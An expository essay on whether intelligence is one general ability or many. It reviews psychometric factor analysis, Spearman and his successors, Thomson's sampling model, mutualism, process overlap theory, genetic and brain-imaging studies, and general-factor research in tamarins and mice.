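# Whether intelligence is one thing or many, and how far a mind can differ from the human kind

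## What would it mean for intelligence to have one dimension or many?

Intelligence is a broad word for the abilities by which people, other animals and some machines learn, solve problems and reach goals. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and psychologists have argued ever since about whether one ability or many lie behind intelligence. Biologists now ask the same about animals, and computer scientists about artificial intelligence (AI). Philosophers disagree about a related question, which is how far a mind could differ from the human kind and whether its ideas of right and wrong could differ too.

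Nobody has found a definition of intelligence that everybody accepts. When Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked two dozen experts for one in 1986, they got two dozen different answers (Gignac and Szodorai 2024, *Defining intelligence*). Each field still has a working definition. Psychologists who study tests mostly mean a very general mental capability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, grasp complex ideas and learn quickly, which is roughly the wording that 52 experts signed in the 1990s. Researchers who study animal behaviour mean an individual's ability to learn from its surroundings, use that knowledge effectively in familiar and new situations, and solve new problems (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik 2017, *The evolution of general intelligence*). For AI researchers, Legg and Hutter condensed some seventy definitions into "an agent's ability to achieve goals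 in a wide range of environments" (2007, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*).

Some of the definitions in that collection include an answer to whether intelligence is one thing or many, before any evidence is considered. The psychologist Arthur Jensen defined intelligence as a general factor common to all types of performance. Anne Anastasi, another psychologist, defined it as a composite of several functions and said it was not a single ability.

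Researchers also disagree about whether skill gained through practice counts as intelligence. Two college students each spent about 250 hours learning to repeat strings of digits and reached 68 and 82 digits, while a typical adult manages seven. Gignac and Szodorai call this expertise, not intelligence, because the task was no longer new to the students. They criticize Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence because it doesn't require the goals to be new.

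The word "general" can also confuse, because it means different things in AI and in test psychology. In AI it usually means that a system can do a wide range of things, or as many as a human can. In test psychology it refers to what different tests have in common when many people take them, and it applies to weak performers as much as to strong ones. A system could be general in the AI sense even if no other system existed, but the psychologists' sense is defined only by comparing many test-takers.

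### Three questions

"Is intelligence one thing?" can be a question about correlation, or whether individuals in a population who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. It can also be about ranking, or whether different species or AI systems can be placed in a single order from less to more intelligent. Or it can be about mechanism, or whether an individual uses the same machinery for all these tasks. People easily confuse these questions, but answering yes to one doesn't settle the other two.

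A correlation between abilities doesn't show that a single mechanism performs them all. Neglected cars have worse brakes, lights and steering than well-kept ones, so these qualities correlate across cars, even though no single part does the braking, lighting and steering. In a commentary published with the article by Burkart and colleagues, Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch make a similar argument about biology. Harmful mutations that affect several mental abilities will tend to damage all of them, so the abilities should correlate within most animal species whether or not the species has any general ability. Nor does a lack of correlation rule out a single mechanism, because one that did all the mental work equally well in everyone would produce no differences between individuals and hence no correlations.

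Whether species can be ranked by intelligence is a separate question. Burkart and colleagues write a small g for the factor found among members of one species and a capital G for the one found across species. Arden and Zietsch warn that the two may have unrelated causes. They also remark that "a smart elephant makes a lousy bat", and doubt that species fall into a neat order.

### Correlations, components and factors

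A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together across individuals. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread. If two tests correlate at 0.5, people who are one standard deviation above average on one test will be, on average, half a standard deviation above average on the other. When all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another, psychologists call this a positive manifold. Human test batteries, which are sets of different tests taken by the same people, regularly show one, and Gignac and Szodorai put the average correlation at about 0.45 to 0.50.

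If four tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, and each is scaled so that its variance (the square of its standard deviation) is 1, their variances add up to 4. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the tests on which people differ most, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Because the four tests are interchangeable here, each gets a weight of 1/2. The variance of that sum is (4 × 1 + 12 × 0.5) / 4 = 2.5, where the 12 counts each pair of tests twice. This first component therefore accounts for 2.5 of the 4 units of variance, or 62.5%. If the tests do not correlate at all, the twelve cross terms are zero and the component accounts for 1 of the 4 units, or 25%.

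With four tests, the first component must explain at least 25% of the variance, so a figure of 25% is no evidence that the tests have anything in common. With ten tests the minimum is 10%, and if every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the first component explains 55%. The percentage for a first component means little unless you know how many tests were used.

Factor analysis models each score as a common factor multiplied by that test's loading, plus a remainder peculiar to the test. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. If four tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, each has a loading of about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5), and the factor accounts for 50% of the variance. The component came out higher, at 62.5%, because it also includes some of what is peculiar to each test. In human batteries the general factor, or g, typically accounts for 35 to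 50% of the variance, according to Gignac and Szodorai, so the invented example is fairly realistic. At least half of the variance in scores therefore lies outside g.

Some of the variation outside the general factor has a structure. If verbal tests correlate more strongly with each other than with spatial tests, one factor cannot reproduce all the correlations, and the analyst adds group factors, which only some of the tests share. A battery can have both a general factor and several group factors, as the most widely recognised model of human abilities does, so for test scores the answer to "one or many?" can be both.

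### A factor belongs to a population

One person's scores on four tests aren't enough to compute a correlation between the tests. Even Jensen, one of the main defenders of the general factor, g, thought it was a misunderstanding to call g a psychological process, because it appears only in data on how people vary.

The correlation between two tests also depends on who takes them. Suppose two groups of equal size take two tests, and within each group both tests have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated. Suppose also that one group's mean is 2 points higher on both tests, perhaps because only its members went to school. If the groups are pooled, each group's mean lies 1 point from the pooled mean, which raises the variance of each test from 1 to 2 and the covariance of the two tests (the average product of people's deviations from the two means) from 0 to 1. The correlation here is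 the covariance divided by the variance, so it rises from 0 to 0.5, even though no one's abilities have changed and the tests are still uncorrelated within each group.

Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, tested whether a person who does better than usual at one task on a given day also does better than usual at others. They had 101 adults in their twenties and early thirties do nine tasks of memory and perceptual speed on about 100 days each. Their index of how evenly the nine tasks contribute to the leading component has a maximum of 3. It was 2.93 for differences between people, 2.08 for day-to-day differences within a person, and 1.06 for those daily differences once the researchers had removed the slow gains from practice. For almost all the tasks, using the correlations between tasks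 found across people to predict these remaining daily ups and downs worked no better than guessing the person's own average.

Gignac and Szodorai take the same study as support for a real general ability, because working memory and memory for events still varied together within persons. They do call the sample small and the tasks too narrow. Another reason for caution is that a person's general ability, if she has one, may hardly change in six months. If so, it could not show up in daily ups and downs, which have more to do with things like motivation. The study does show that the pattern found between people is a poor guide to the pattern within one person.

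The same problem arises in research on emotions. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* cites work by Fisher and colleagues in which more fearful people were also more avoidant, but a few individuals became more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid of it.

None of this rules out a general ability, meaning a single real capacity in each individual that causes the general factor, g. But it does make that capacity a hypothesis about the factor rather than another name for it. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares two cases. If you factor-analyse readings from mediocre thermometers in many places, the factor will be temperature, which causes the readings. An economic index also summarises many figures in one number, but it doesn't cause them. Factor analysis alone can't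 show whether g is like temperature or like the index. If separate abilities all help each other grow by the same amount, their correlations will be exactly those that a single common cause with equal loadings would produce.

Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) go further in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, calling general intelligence a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait. That seems too strong. If the correlations fit both accounts, they can neither prove nor refute a general ability, and the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as from studies of how abilities develop or what happens when people train one of them.

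### Why several dimensions give only a partial order

Suppose three agents take two tests. Agent A scores 9 and 3, B scores 5 and 5, and C scores 4 and 4. B beats C on both tests, so B ranks above C no matter which test matters more. A is far ahead of B on the first test but behind on the second, so the scores alone don't rank one above the other. Mathematicians call an ordering that ranks some pairs but not others a partial order.

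To rank all three, someone has to choose weights. If A's best test counts for more than a third of the total, A comes first. If it counts for between a sixth and a third, A falls between B and C, and if it counts for less than a sixth, A comes last. A plain average is also a choice of weights, and it puts A first, with 6 against 5 and 4. If there were a single underlying dimension, no one would have to choose weights, because, as *Intelligence and Cognitive Development* notes, all individuals could then be ranked.

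A positive manifold eases the problem but does not remove it. If scores on the earlier four tests, which correlate at 0.5, are bell-shaped, the chance that one of two randomly chosen people beats the other on all four is 40%. It would be 12.5% if the tests were uncorrelated. Ranking the other 60% of pairs still requires weighting the tests.

The general factor supplies weights for different tests, which is part of its appeal. But those weights come from how scores varied in one population on one battery, and they reflect how well each test predicts results on the others, not how much it should matter. Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence instead sets weights by a rule about environments. In *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers studying animals have often applied weights without saying so, because they overrate skills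 that resemble human ones. Bräuer and colleagues prefer to speak of cognition, which they define as adaptive information processing in the broadest sense, to avoid judging which forms of it are more sophisticated.

### Differing about norms

The British psychologist Cyril Burt described intelligence as "intellectual and not emotional or moral". On that view, two minds could have the same strengths and weaknesses on every task and still disagree about what anyone ought to do.

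A norm is a standard for what individuals ought or ought not to do, as opposed to what they usually do. If most people in an office eat lunch at noon, a person who eats at two has done nothing wrong, but a person who eats a colleague's lunch has broken a norm. A norm can also remain in force when people often break it, as they do the norm against lying. Moral reasoning is working out what one ought to do, or judging what somebody did, from the considerations for and against it.

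Another mind's thinking about norms could differ from ours in its verdicts, in how it reaches them, or in its concepts. Suppose someone promises a dying friend to keep a secret, then learns that telling it would spare the friend's family some grief. Two minds could disagree about whether to tell, but humans disagree about such cases too, and each side can follow the other's argument.

Minds that agree on keeping a secret they promised to keep may have reached that answer in different ways. One might hold that a promise is binding whatever the consequences, another might have estimated that breaking promises does more harm than good in the long run, and a third might repeat the answer most people have given in similar cases. They may disagree if the details change, for instance if no one could ever find out that the promise had been broken.

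A mind could also differ from ours more deeply, in its concepts. It might have no notion of a promise, or of owing anything to a particular individual, and think only of outcomes as better or worse. It might sort actions by a standard that no human language has a word for. Such a mind could still keep the secret. This difference is the hardest to detect, because a human investigator has to ask questions using human concepts, and a mind could give the same answers we would without sharing those concepts.

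## Is there one general ability behind human test scores?

The case for a general ability began with Spearman's *General Intelligence* (1904), a study of a few dozen English schoolchildren. Spearman compared boys' exam results at a preparatory school with how small a difference in pitch they could hear. He plucked a stringed instrument twice, and each boy wrote down which note was higher. His main results come from 22 boys, all of whom took music lessons. Their marks in classics correlated at 0.83 with their marks in French, 0.70 with mathematics and 0.66 with pitch discrimination. The weakest correlation, 0.40, was between pitch discrimination and musical talent, while musical talent correlated at 0.63 with classics.

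### From Spearman to Carroll

Spearman noticed that classics had the highest correlations with almost everything else in these figures, followed by French, English and mathematics, and that this order hardly changed whichever subject he compared them with. A single common factor would produce this pattern. The correlation between two tests would then be the product of their loadings on that factor. If you split four tests into two pairs and multiplied the two correlations, you would get the product of all four loadings, however you paired the tests. For classics, French, English and mathematics, the three possible pairings give 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are nearly equal.

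Spearman concluded that when two mental activities are at all different, they correlate only because both draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The bracketed words allow for more than one ability. He also wrote that the claim needed far more evidence. His boldest result was that general intelligence and a general power of sensory discrimination coincide completely. He reached it by correcting for measurement error, dividing the observed correlation by a figure for how well different measures of the same thing agreed. Among 24 village children, this raised a correlation of 0.38 to 1.01. No correlation can exceed 1, so the correction was clearly unreliable in so small a group.

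He also found an exception to his own rule. What two Latin exercises had in common overlapped by only 74% with what two French exercises had in common, so the exercises in each language also shared something specific to that language. Psychologists would now call this a group factor.

In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone analysed students' scores on 56 tests and described about seven group factors, which he called "primary mental abilities", such as word fluency, number, memory and spatial visualisation, with no general factor above them. His disagreement with Spearman was partly about method. An analyst can rotate a set of factors, replacing them with new combinations that reproduce the correlations between tests exactly as well. Thurstone rotated his until each test loaded on as few factors as possible, which spreads any general factor across the narrower ones. He later allowed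 the primary abilities to correlate with one another. They did, and a factor analysis of those correlations produced a general factor again.

John Carroll settled much of this argument in 1993 by re-analysing more than 460 sets of test data. His model has many narrow abilities at the bottom, about eight broad ones above them, and a general factor at the top. Bryan (2020) reports that researchers now distinguish 17 or more broad abilities.

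Two of the broad abilities are fluid ability, which people use to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallised ability, which is acquired knowledge such as vocabulary. Raymond Cattell, who distinguished them, proposed in his investment theory that people use fluid ability to gain crystallised ability. The distinction has held up better than the theory. Cattell and his student John Horn expected genes to influence fluid ability more than crystallised ability, but Johnson and Bouchard (2005) report that studies have repeatedly contradicted this.

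### How much the general factor covers

Textbooks often say that the general factor, g, accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in test scores. The figure depends on which tests people take and how the analyst calculates it. In *Just one g*, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) list the g loadings of 42 tests. The average of the squared loadings is 38%, which means that g accounts for an average of 38% of the variance in a single test. But they suggest "perhaps half" as a fair generalisation about mental ability. They also warn against treating the rest as noise, because tests from different batteries share some of it.

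One study mainly tested whether different test batteries contain the same general factor. The 436 adults in it, most of them twins raised apart or the twins' relatives and spouses, took three batteries with no task in common. One emphasised verbal knowledge and finding rules, another emphasised non-verbal reasoning and picturing patterns, and the third was a standard intelligence test on which people mostly answered in their own words. The general factors of the three batteries correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. *Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the comparison with five batteries, and *Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests the Same?* (Floyd, 2013) found strong correlations among children too.

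The correlation is weaker when the second battery tests school learning. Kaufman (2012) reports that among children and teenagers, the general factor in ability tests correlates at 0.83 with the general factor in tests of reading, mathematics and other school subjects.

These results answer an old objection from Horn and others that g is whatever the designers of a battery happened to put into it. A narrow battery can still skew g, and Carroll wrote that a general factor is "flavored" by its ingredients. But the near-perfect correlations don't show that g is one ability. If the mind had a thousand unrelated processes and each of two broad batteries required nearly all of them, people's totals on the two batteries would agree almost perfectly, even though there was no general ability to measure.

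In the study by Johnson and colleagues, the three vocabulary tests had higher loadings on g (0.81 or 0.82) than Raven's matrices (0.67), a set of puzzles in which you complete a pattern of shapes. This is surprising if you think of g as pure reasoning, especially since many psychologists regard Raven's matrices as the best single measure of g. However, the researchers showed the puzzles on slides and without a time limit, which may have affected the loading.

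The general factor, g, is also weaker among able people. Their scores on different tests correlate less with one another, so g accounts for less of the variance. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2022), in *Attention control and process overlap theory*, trace the observation to Spearman, who called it a law of diminishing returns, and cite recent studies that support it. Some of the effect could come from tests that are too easy at the top, because a test can't distinguish among the best people if they all get nearly full marks. If the rest is real, a single score describes a weak performer better than a strong one, whose abilities are more likely to be uneven.

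### Gardner and Sternberg

Howard Gardner and Robert Sternberg have both argued that scores on different mental tests correlate positively because the tests are narrow. Most test batteries consist of short problems with one right answer, which people solve alone at a desk. Correlations between scores on such problems provide little evidence about abilities the tests don't measure.

Gardner proposed seven intelligences in 1983 and later added an eighth. They are linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal (understanding other people), intrapersonal (understanding oneself) and naturalistic (recognising kinds of plants, animals and objects). His best evidence, which isn't correlational, is that a brain injury can take away speech and leave musical ability intact, that some people who can't live independently play the piano or calculate dates brilliantly, and that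 abilities mature at different ages. Spearman saw a similar split between abilities in his own school, where the best musician was far from the top of the class.

Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon tested Gardner's theory in 2006 by giving 200 adults two tests for each of his eight intelligences. The linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests all had substantial loadings on one general factor. The other tests, especially the bodily ones, had lower loadings. So the intelligences that depend most on thinking are not independent of one another, and the ones that best fit Gardner's theory are what many psychologists would call talents or personality traits. Gardner's clinical cases do show that the brain has separate machinery for speech and for music, but this is compatible with a general factor, since people who are good at one may still tend to be better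 than average at the other.

Sternberg's theory, from the 1980s, divides intelligence into analytical, creative and practical parts. The case for practical intelligence rests on people who do well in daily life at tasks they fail on paper. Brazilian children who sold fruit and sweets in the street got almost every sum right at their stalls, but far fewer when researchers gave them the same sums as written exercises. Sternberg's Rainbow Project added creative and practical tests to school grades and the SAT, the American college entrance test. This improved predictions of students' first-year college grades and reduced the differences between ethnic groups.

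Sternberg's theory is weakest in its claim that the three parts are separate. In 2003 Nathan Brody re-analysed data from Sternberg's own test and found that the analytical, creative and practical scores correlated with one another and with g. In the Rainbow Project the multiple-choice tests formed one factor, whichever of the three intelligences they were meant to measure. Better prediction is a real achievement, but an extra test can improve prediction without measuring another intelligence if it picks up motivation, fluency in writing or knowledge of how colleges work. The case of the street sellers is harder to dismiss. It shows that a test score can badly underestimate what someone can do, which is a problem for anyone who treats a single score as a measure of general ability.

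### What could produce the factor

The simplest explanation of the positive manifold is that all the tests draw on one ability, which some people have more of than others. Researchers have proposed several candidates, including mental energy, mental speed and working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind while using it). Troche, von Gugelberg and colleagues write in *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* (2021) that nobody has yet found a single process that fully accounts for the correlations.

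Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed in 1916 that test scores can have a general factor without a general ability. Suppose the mind has N small processes, and how well each one works varies independently, with a variance of 1. A test draws at random on a fraction p of them, and a person's score is the sum of how well those processes work in her. The scores then have a variance of pN. A second test draws on a fraction q, so its scores have a variance of qN.

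On average, pqN processes will be common to both tests. Because the processes are independent, only the common ones contribute to the covariance, which is therefore pqN. To get the correlation, divide the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations:

pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq)

Suppose two tests draw on random shares p and q of a large set of unrelated, equally weighted processes. Their scores will correlate at about √(pq). If each test draws on half of the processes, the correlation is 0.5. If one draws on 40% and the other on 90%, it is 0.6. Since √(pq) equals √p × √q, these are the same correlations the tests would have if their loadings on a single factor were √p and √q. Four tests that all correlate at 0.5 might therefore share a general ability on which each has a loading of 0.71, or each might draw on a random half of a thousand unrelated processes.

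Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived this sampling model in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. According to *Measuring mental capacity*, it is statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's model, although the two imply radically different pictures of how the brain works. Tredoux (2025) criticizes the model in *A gaggle of g's*, noting that Thomson himself disclaimed any belief that the mind physically works this way and arguing that the model only restates Spearman's ideas from another starting point. That is fair as far as the correlations go, but improving one of Thomson's processes would raise scores only on the tests that draw on it, whereas improving a general ability would raise scores on all of them.

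Some other findings are hard to explain with the sampling model. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although a narrow test ought to draw on few processes. They also noted that brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest. If tests draw on processes at random, damage should lower scores on many tests. Van der Maas and colleagues aren't sure that these findings are robust.

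A third explanation is that abilities help each other grow. *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006) introduced this idea under the name of mutualism and borrowed its mathematics from ecology, where similar equations describe species that benefit one another. For each ability i, the growth equation is

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the present level of the ability, say vocabulary, and dxᵢ/dt is its growth rate. The first term after the equals sign is the growth the ability would have on its own, at a pace set by the constant aᵢ. This growth speeds up at first, because a child who knows more words learns new ones more easily, and then slows as xᵢ approaches Kᵢ, the level at which the ability would stop growing without outside help. Kᵢ depends on the person's genes and environment.

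The second term adds up the help from all the other abilities. Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j, such as reasoning, helps vocabulary. The help is proportional to the levels of both abilities, so reasoning helps vocabulary little when a child knows hardly any words yet. The model assumes M is the same for everyone.

Each ability stops growing when it reaches its own limit plus the help it gets from the others, or xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. If a person has only two abilities, with limits of 10 and 5, and each helps the other with a strength M of 0.2, the abilities end up at about 11.5 and 7.3. A high limit on either ability raises both. In a population where the two limits vary equally but are uncorrelated, the abilities will correlate at 2M/(1 + M²), or 0.38 when M is 0.2. The scores therefore show a general factor even though no one started with a general ability.

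When there are many abilities, the links between them can be weak, and some can be missing or even slightly harmful. Van der Maas and colleagues see this as an advantage, because learning one skill usually does little for others unless they are closely related.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed another explanation, process overlap theory, in 2016. Like Thomson, they think test scores correlate because the tests draw on some of the same processes, but they also specify which processes matter most. These are executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, which people use in many kinds of task. There doesn't have to be a single process that every test uses. Verbal and spatial tests might share one executive process, spatial and number tests another, and number and verbal tests a third.

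Process overlap theory differs from Thomson's model mainly in treating executive processes as a bottleneck. In Thomson's model the processes add up, so a strong one can make up for a weak one, but in process overlap theory strong specific skills can't make up for weak executive processes. Suppose, to simplify, that a reader answers a question correctly only if she stays focused on the passage and knows the words in it. If she knows the words for 90% of the questions but stays focused for only 40%, she will get about 36% right. If she also stays focused on only 40% of spatial puzzles, she can't solve more than 40% of them, however good her spatial skills. Someone who stays focused 95% of the time will fail mostly where she lacks a specific skill. This would explain why correlations between tests are weaker among high scorers, since their executive processes seldom limit them and they differ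 mainly in specific skills.

### A cause or an index

All four explanations can account for a positive manifold and a general factor. They differ on whether g causes test scores, as temperature causes thermometer readings, or only summarises abilities, as a price index summarises prices. In the sampling model, mutualism and process overlap theory, g is a summary, so a person's g is high because her various abilities are high.

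A table of correlations between adults' scores won't settle whether there is one general ability, because it only shows how scores go together after the abilities have developed. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, a set of notes on the subject, suggests one possible exception. If one factor is at work, a single number fixes a person's expected scores on all the tests, so on a graph with an axis for each test, everyone's expected scores lie along one line. If Thomson was right and there are more processes than tests, the expected scores could lie anywhere. The difference would be hard to see in real scores, because error and effects peculiar to each test scatter people off the line.

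The boundary between a cause and an index isn't always clear either. Kovacs and Conway treat g as an index but broad abilities, such as fluid ability, as real causes of scores. Burgoyne and colleagues find it hard to see why fluid ability could be a cause if g can't. In Kovacs and Conway's model, both consist entirely of executive processes, and in actual data the two often correlate almost perfectly.

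### Watching abilities grow

Mutualism and single-cause theories predict different patterns of development. If vocabulary and reasoning help each other, young people with large vocabularies should later improve more in reasoning, and good reasoners should learn more words. If a single general ability drives both, neither should directly affect the other.

Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 on vocabulary and matrix puzzles, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. They modelled each person's change on one test as β times their first score on that test plus γ times their first score on the other. A negative β means that people who start high gain less, and a positive γ means that the other ability helps. They compared three models: mutualism, in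 which both γs can differ from zero; Cattell's investment theory, in which reasoning helps vocabulary but not the reverse; and a single general factor behind both tests.

The mutualism model clearly did best. On one standard measure, it was about 20 million times as likely as either rival to be the best of the three. Both γs were positive, but the effects were modest. People's first vocabulary scores accounted for about 4% of the differences in how much they gained in reasoning, and their first reasoning scores accounted for about 2% of the differences in vocabulary gains.

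Mutualism's lead also depends on how the general-factor model is set up. Kievit and colleagues tried three versions, which handled age differently, and scored them on an index that penalises complicated models. Mutualism beat two of them by 29 and 46 points and the strongest by only 7, which is still a clear lead. A bigger worry is that the study used just two tests, and a general factor based on two tests is a poor substitute for one based on a full battery. Nobody assigned vocabularies at random, either. A teenager who reasons well may land in a more demanding class and hear more unusual words there, in which case school accounts for part of the vocabulary growth. The researchers mention this possibility, and think it most likely that there is a general factor and that abilities also help each other grow.

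Mutualism proposes that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated only by helping each other. If so, the general factor should be weak in small children and grow stronger. Gilles Gignac found no evidence of mutualism in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2014), which estimated the factor's strength in about 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. That strength rose slightly until about age 10, and much or all of the rise seemed to come from older children having taken more subtests.

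This counts against the purest form of mutualism, in which abilities start out uncorrelated and take years to become correlated. It is less of a problem if much of the mutual help happens before the age of two and a half, or if children differ in some general way from the start and mutual help then widens the gaps. Gignac stresses the limitations of his study.

He later also argued that if many abilities influence each other in pairs, it would be a remarkable coincidence for one general factor to account for all their correlations. Some positive correlations between group factors should be left over, but he found none in several sets of data. According to a later summary they wrote with colleagues, Han van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan replied that his main premise was wrong. They are partly right mathematically, since abilities that all help each other equally leave no such correlations. Real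 abilities presumably don't help each other equally, though, so it is still unclear how large the leftover correlations should be.

### Testing the bottleneck

Process overlap theory makes claims about attention, which psychologists can measure directly. Burgoyne and colleagues analysed data from 399 adults aged 18 to 35 who had taken tests of attention control, working memory, fluid reasoning and hearing. In one of the attention tasks, people reported which way an arrow was pointing while the arrows around it pointed the opposite way. When the researchers fitted a general factor to the four abilities, attention control had a loading of 0.98 on it, and the other three had loadings between 0.72 and 0.81.

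Attention control also accounted for much of what the other abilities had in common. Fluid reasoning correlated at 0.58 with the ability to tell sounds apart, but the correlation disappeared once the researchers took attention into account. This may explain Spearman's finding that boys with a good ear for pitch were good at Latin. The same adjustment lowered the correlation between working memory and reasoning from 0.70 to 0.37. The correlation between working memory and telling sounds apart went from 0.38 to −0.48, and the researchers have no good explanation for that.

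A loading of 0.98 isn't enough to conclude that g is simply attention control, because the battery had no tests of vocabulary or general knowledge. Burgoyne and colleagues say they don't know whether the result would hold if those tests were included. The omission is serious because vocabulary had some of the highest loadings in the study by Johnson and colleagues.

Troche and colleagues tested a more specific prediction of process overlap theory. If g results from several more or less independent executive processes, different kinds of attention should each explain a different part of the correlations. They re-analysed data from 228 young adults who had taken tests of reasoning, mental speed and memory. The participants had also done three other tasks: ignoring distracting arrows, watching a long stream of letters for an italic X, and making simple choices as fast as they could. Performance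 on all three tasks was related to g, but the tasks explained the same part of it. The researchers concluded that their results did not support the theory, although other executive processes might still behave as Kovacs and Conway expect.

Both studies fit the idea of one broad capacity for controlled attention better than the idea of several separate processes. Neither shows that this capacity causes good scores on everything else, since nobody changed people's attention and measured the effect on their reasoning.

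### Genes and brains

Finding g in people's DNA might suggest that it is more than an accident of how tests are built. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* (Procopio, Keser and colleagues, 2025) combined large studies that had searched the genome for variants associated with high or low scores on 12 tests. The scores on seven of the tests, mostly non-verbal, came from British adults aged 40 to 75, and the scores on the other five, which tested reading and language, came mainly from children.

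A genetic correlation measures how far two tests share the DNA differences that go with high scores. In this study, the genetic correlations between tests averaged 0.45. A common genetic factor accounted for 46.8% of the genetic variance in the tests, and the rest was specific to single tests or shared by only some of them. With the common factor removed, the average correlation fell to −0.07, and over half of the correlations turned negative. The correlation between a test of executive function and a test of verbal and numerical reasoning fell from 0.75 to −0.62.

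Removing a common factor is bound to remove most of what the tests share, so the disappearance of the positive correlations is not very surprising. Procopio and colleagues acknowledge some circularity in their method. They also report that a single factor fitted the data poorly, which they attribute partly to differences in participants' ages and the tests used between the two sources. All the participants had European ancestry.

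Even a perfect study of this kind wouldn't decide between the explanations of g, because each predicts shared genetic effects. A variant might improve a general ability, or one of Thomson's processes, which many tests draw on. In the mutualism model, it might raise the limit for vocabulary alone, and reasoning would then benefit as the child grew up. All three would look like a general genetic factor. The specific half of the variance is more informative. The variants the studies picked up explained 16% of the differences in scores on an average test, and 13% after the researchers removed the common factor. So genes can't affect test scores only through one general ability.

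The brain evidence is similar. In *Brain maps of general cognitive functioning*, Moodie, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined scans and test scores from 38,379 people in three British studies. They measured volume, surface area, thickness, curvature and fold depth at almost 300,000 points on the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and related each measure to people's scores on the general factor, g. The associations varied by region, from −0.12 to 0.17, so even the strongest accounted for only about 3% of the differences in g. In an earlier study, total brain volume had a correlation of about 0.28 with g, which accounts for roughly 8%.

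The maps from the three studies had an average correlation of 0.57, so the pattern is not just noise. They also partly matched maps of other properties of the cortex, such as its chemistry and gene activity. No single region appears to be responsible for general ability, and few defenders of a general ability expected one to be. Small traces in many places could come from a single property of the whole brain, such as how efficiently its cells communicate, or from hundreds of separate processes. Most of the participants were also middle-aged or older, so the scans might reflect how well their brains had aged as much as how they had developed.

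## Do animals of the same species differ in a general ability?

Over the past two decades or so, psychologists and biologists have given batteries of tests to mice, monkeys, apes, dogs and several kinds of bird, looking for a positive manifold among members of the same species. A general factor in another species would suggest that one can arise without schooling or language. To learn why test scores correlate, researchers can also rear mice in identical cages or drug them to see which scores change, which they can't do with children.

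### Testing an animal without instructions

Experimenters can't explain a test to a monkey, so they have to set a problem that the monkey already wants to solve. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, tested cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys. In one task, a piece of cereal lay behind a clear plastic barrier, and the monkey had to reach around the barrier instead of grabbing directly for the food. In another, an experimenter hid food behind barrier A five times in a row and then, while the monkey watched, behind barrier B. A monkey that still reached behind A failed.

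A monkey that badly wants the cereal has an advantage over one that doesn't. The researchers kept the tamarins about 10% below the weight they would reach if they ate freely, and tested only those that entered the transport cage voluntarily. These measures make motivation more even but can't make it equal. If every task in a battery rewards success with food, differences in appetite will raise or lower all the scores together and produce a positive manifold that has nothing to do with ability.

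A standard test can mostly measure something other than what it is meant to measure. In the Morris water maze, a mouse swims in a pool until it finds a platform hidden just below the surface, and researchers usually take a short route as a sign of good spatial memory. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* (Sauce and Matzel, 2013) describes a factor analysis of how mice behave in this maze. A tendency to swim along the wall accounted for 49% of the differences between mice, passivity (slow swimming and floating) for 19%, and memory for the platform's position for 13%.

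Researchers can also mistake the effects of past testing for ability. Laboratory and zoo animals often take part in many experiments, and Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023) found in *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* that apes with more research experience tended to do better.

### The general factor in mice

In *Individual Differences in the Expression of a “General” Learning Ability in Mice*, Matzel, Han and colleagues (2003) gave 56 mice from a genetically mixed strain five learning tasks, including finding the way through a maze, telling smells apart and learning that a signal meant a shock. To deal with the effect of motivation, they varied it across tasks, rewarding the mice with food in some and letting them escape or avoid something unpleasant in others. Every mouse could eventually learn every task, so the researchers scored how quickly each one learned.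 Mice that were quick at one task tended to be quick at the others, and the first principal component accounted for 38% of the variance.

The first component would account for 20% of the variance even if the five tasks were unrelated, so 38% is less impressive than it sounds. It implies an average correlation between tasks of at most about 0.22, about half the human figure. Researchers often call the mouse and human percentages similar, as *A Dopaminergic Gene Cluster in the Prefrontal Cortex* does, but the human range of 35 to 50% given earlier is for factors, which account for less of the variance than components do on the same data. If five human tests all correlated at 0.45, their first component would account for 56%.

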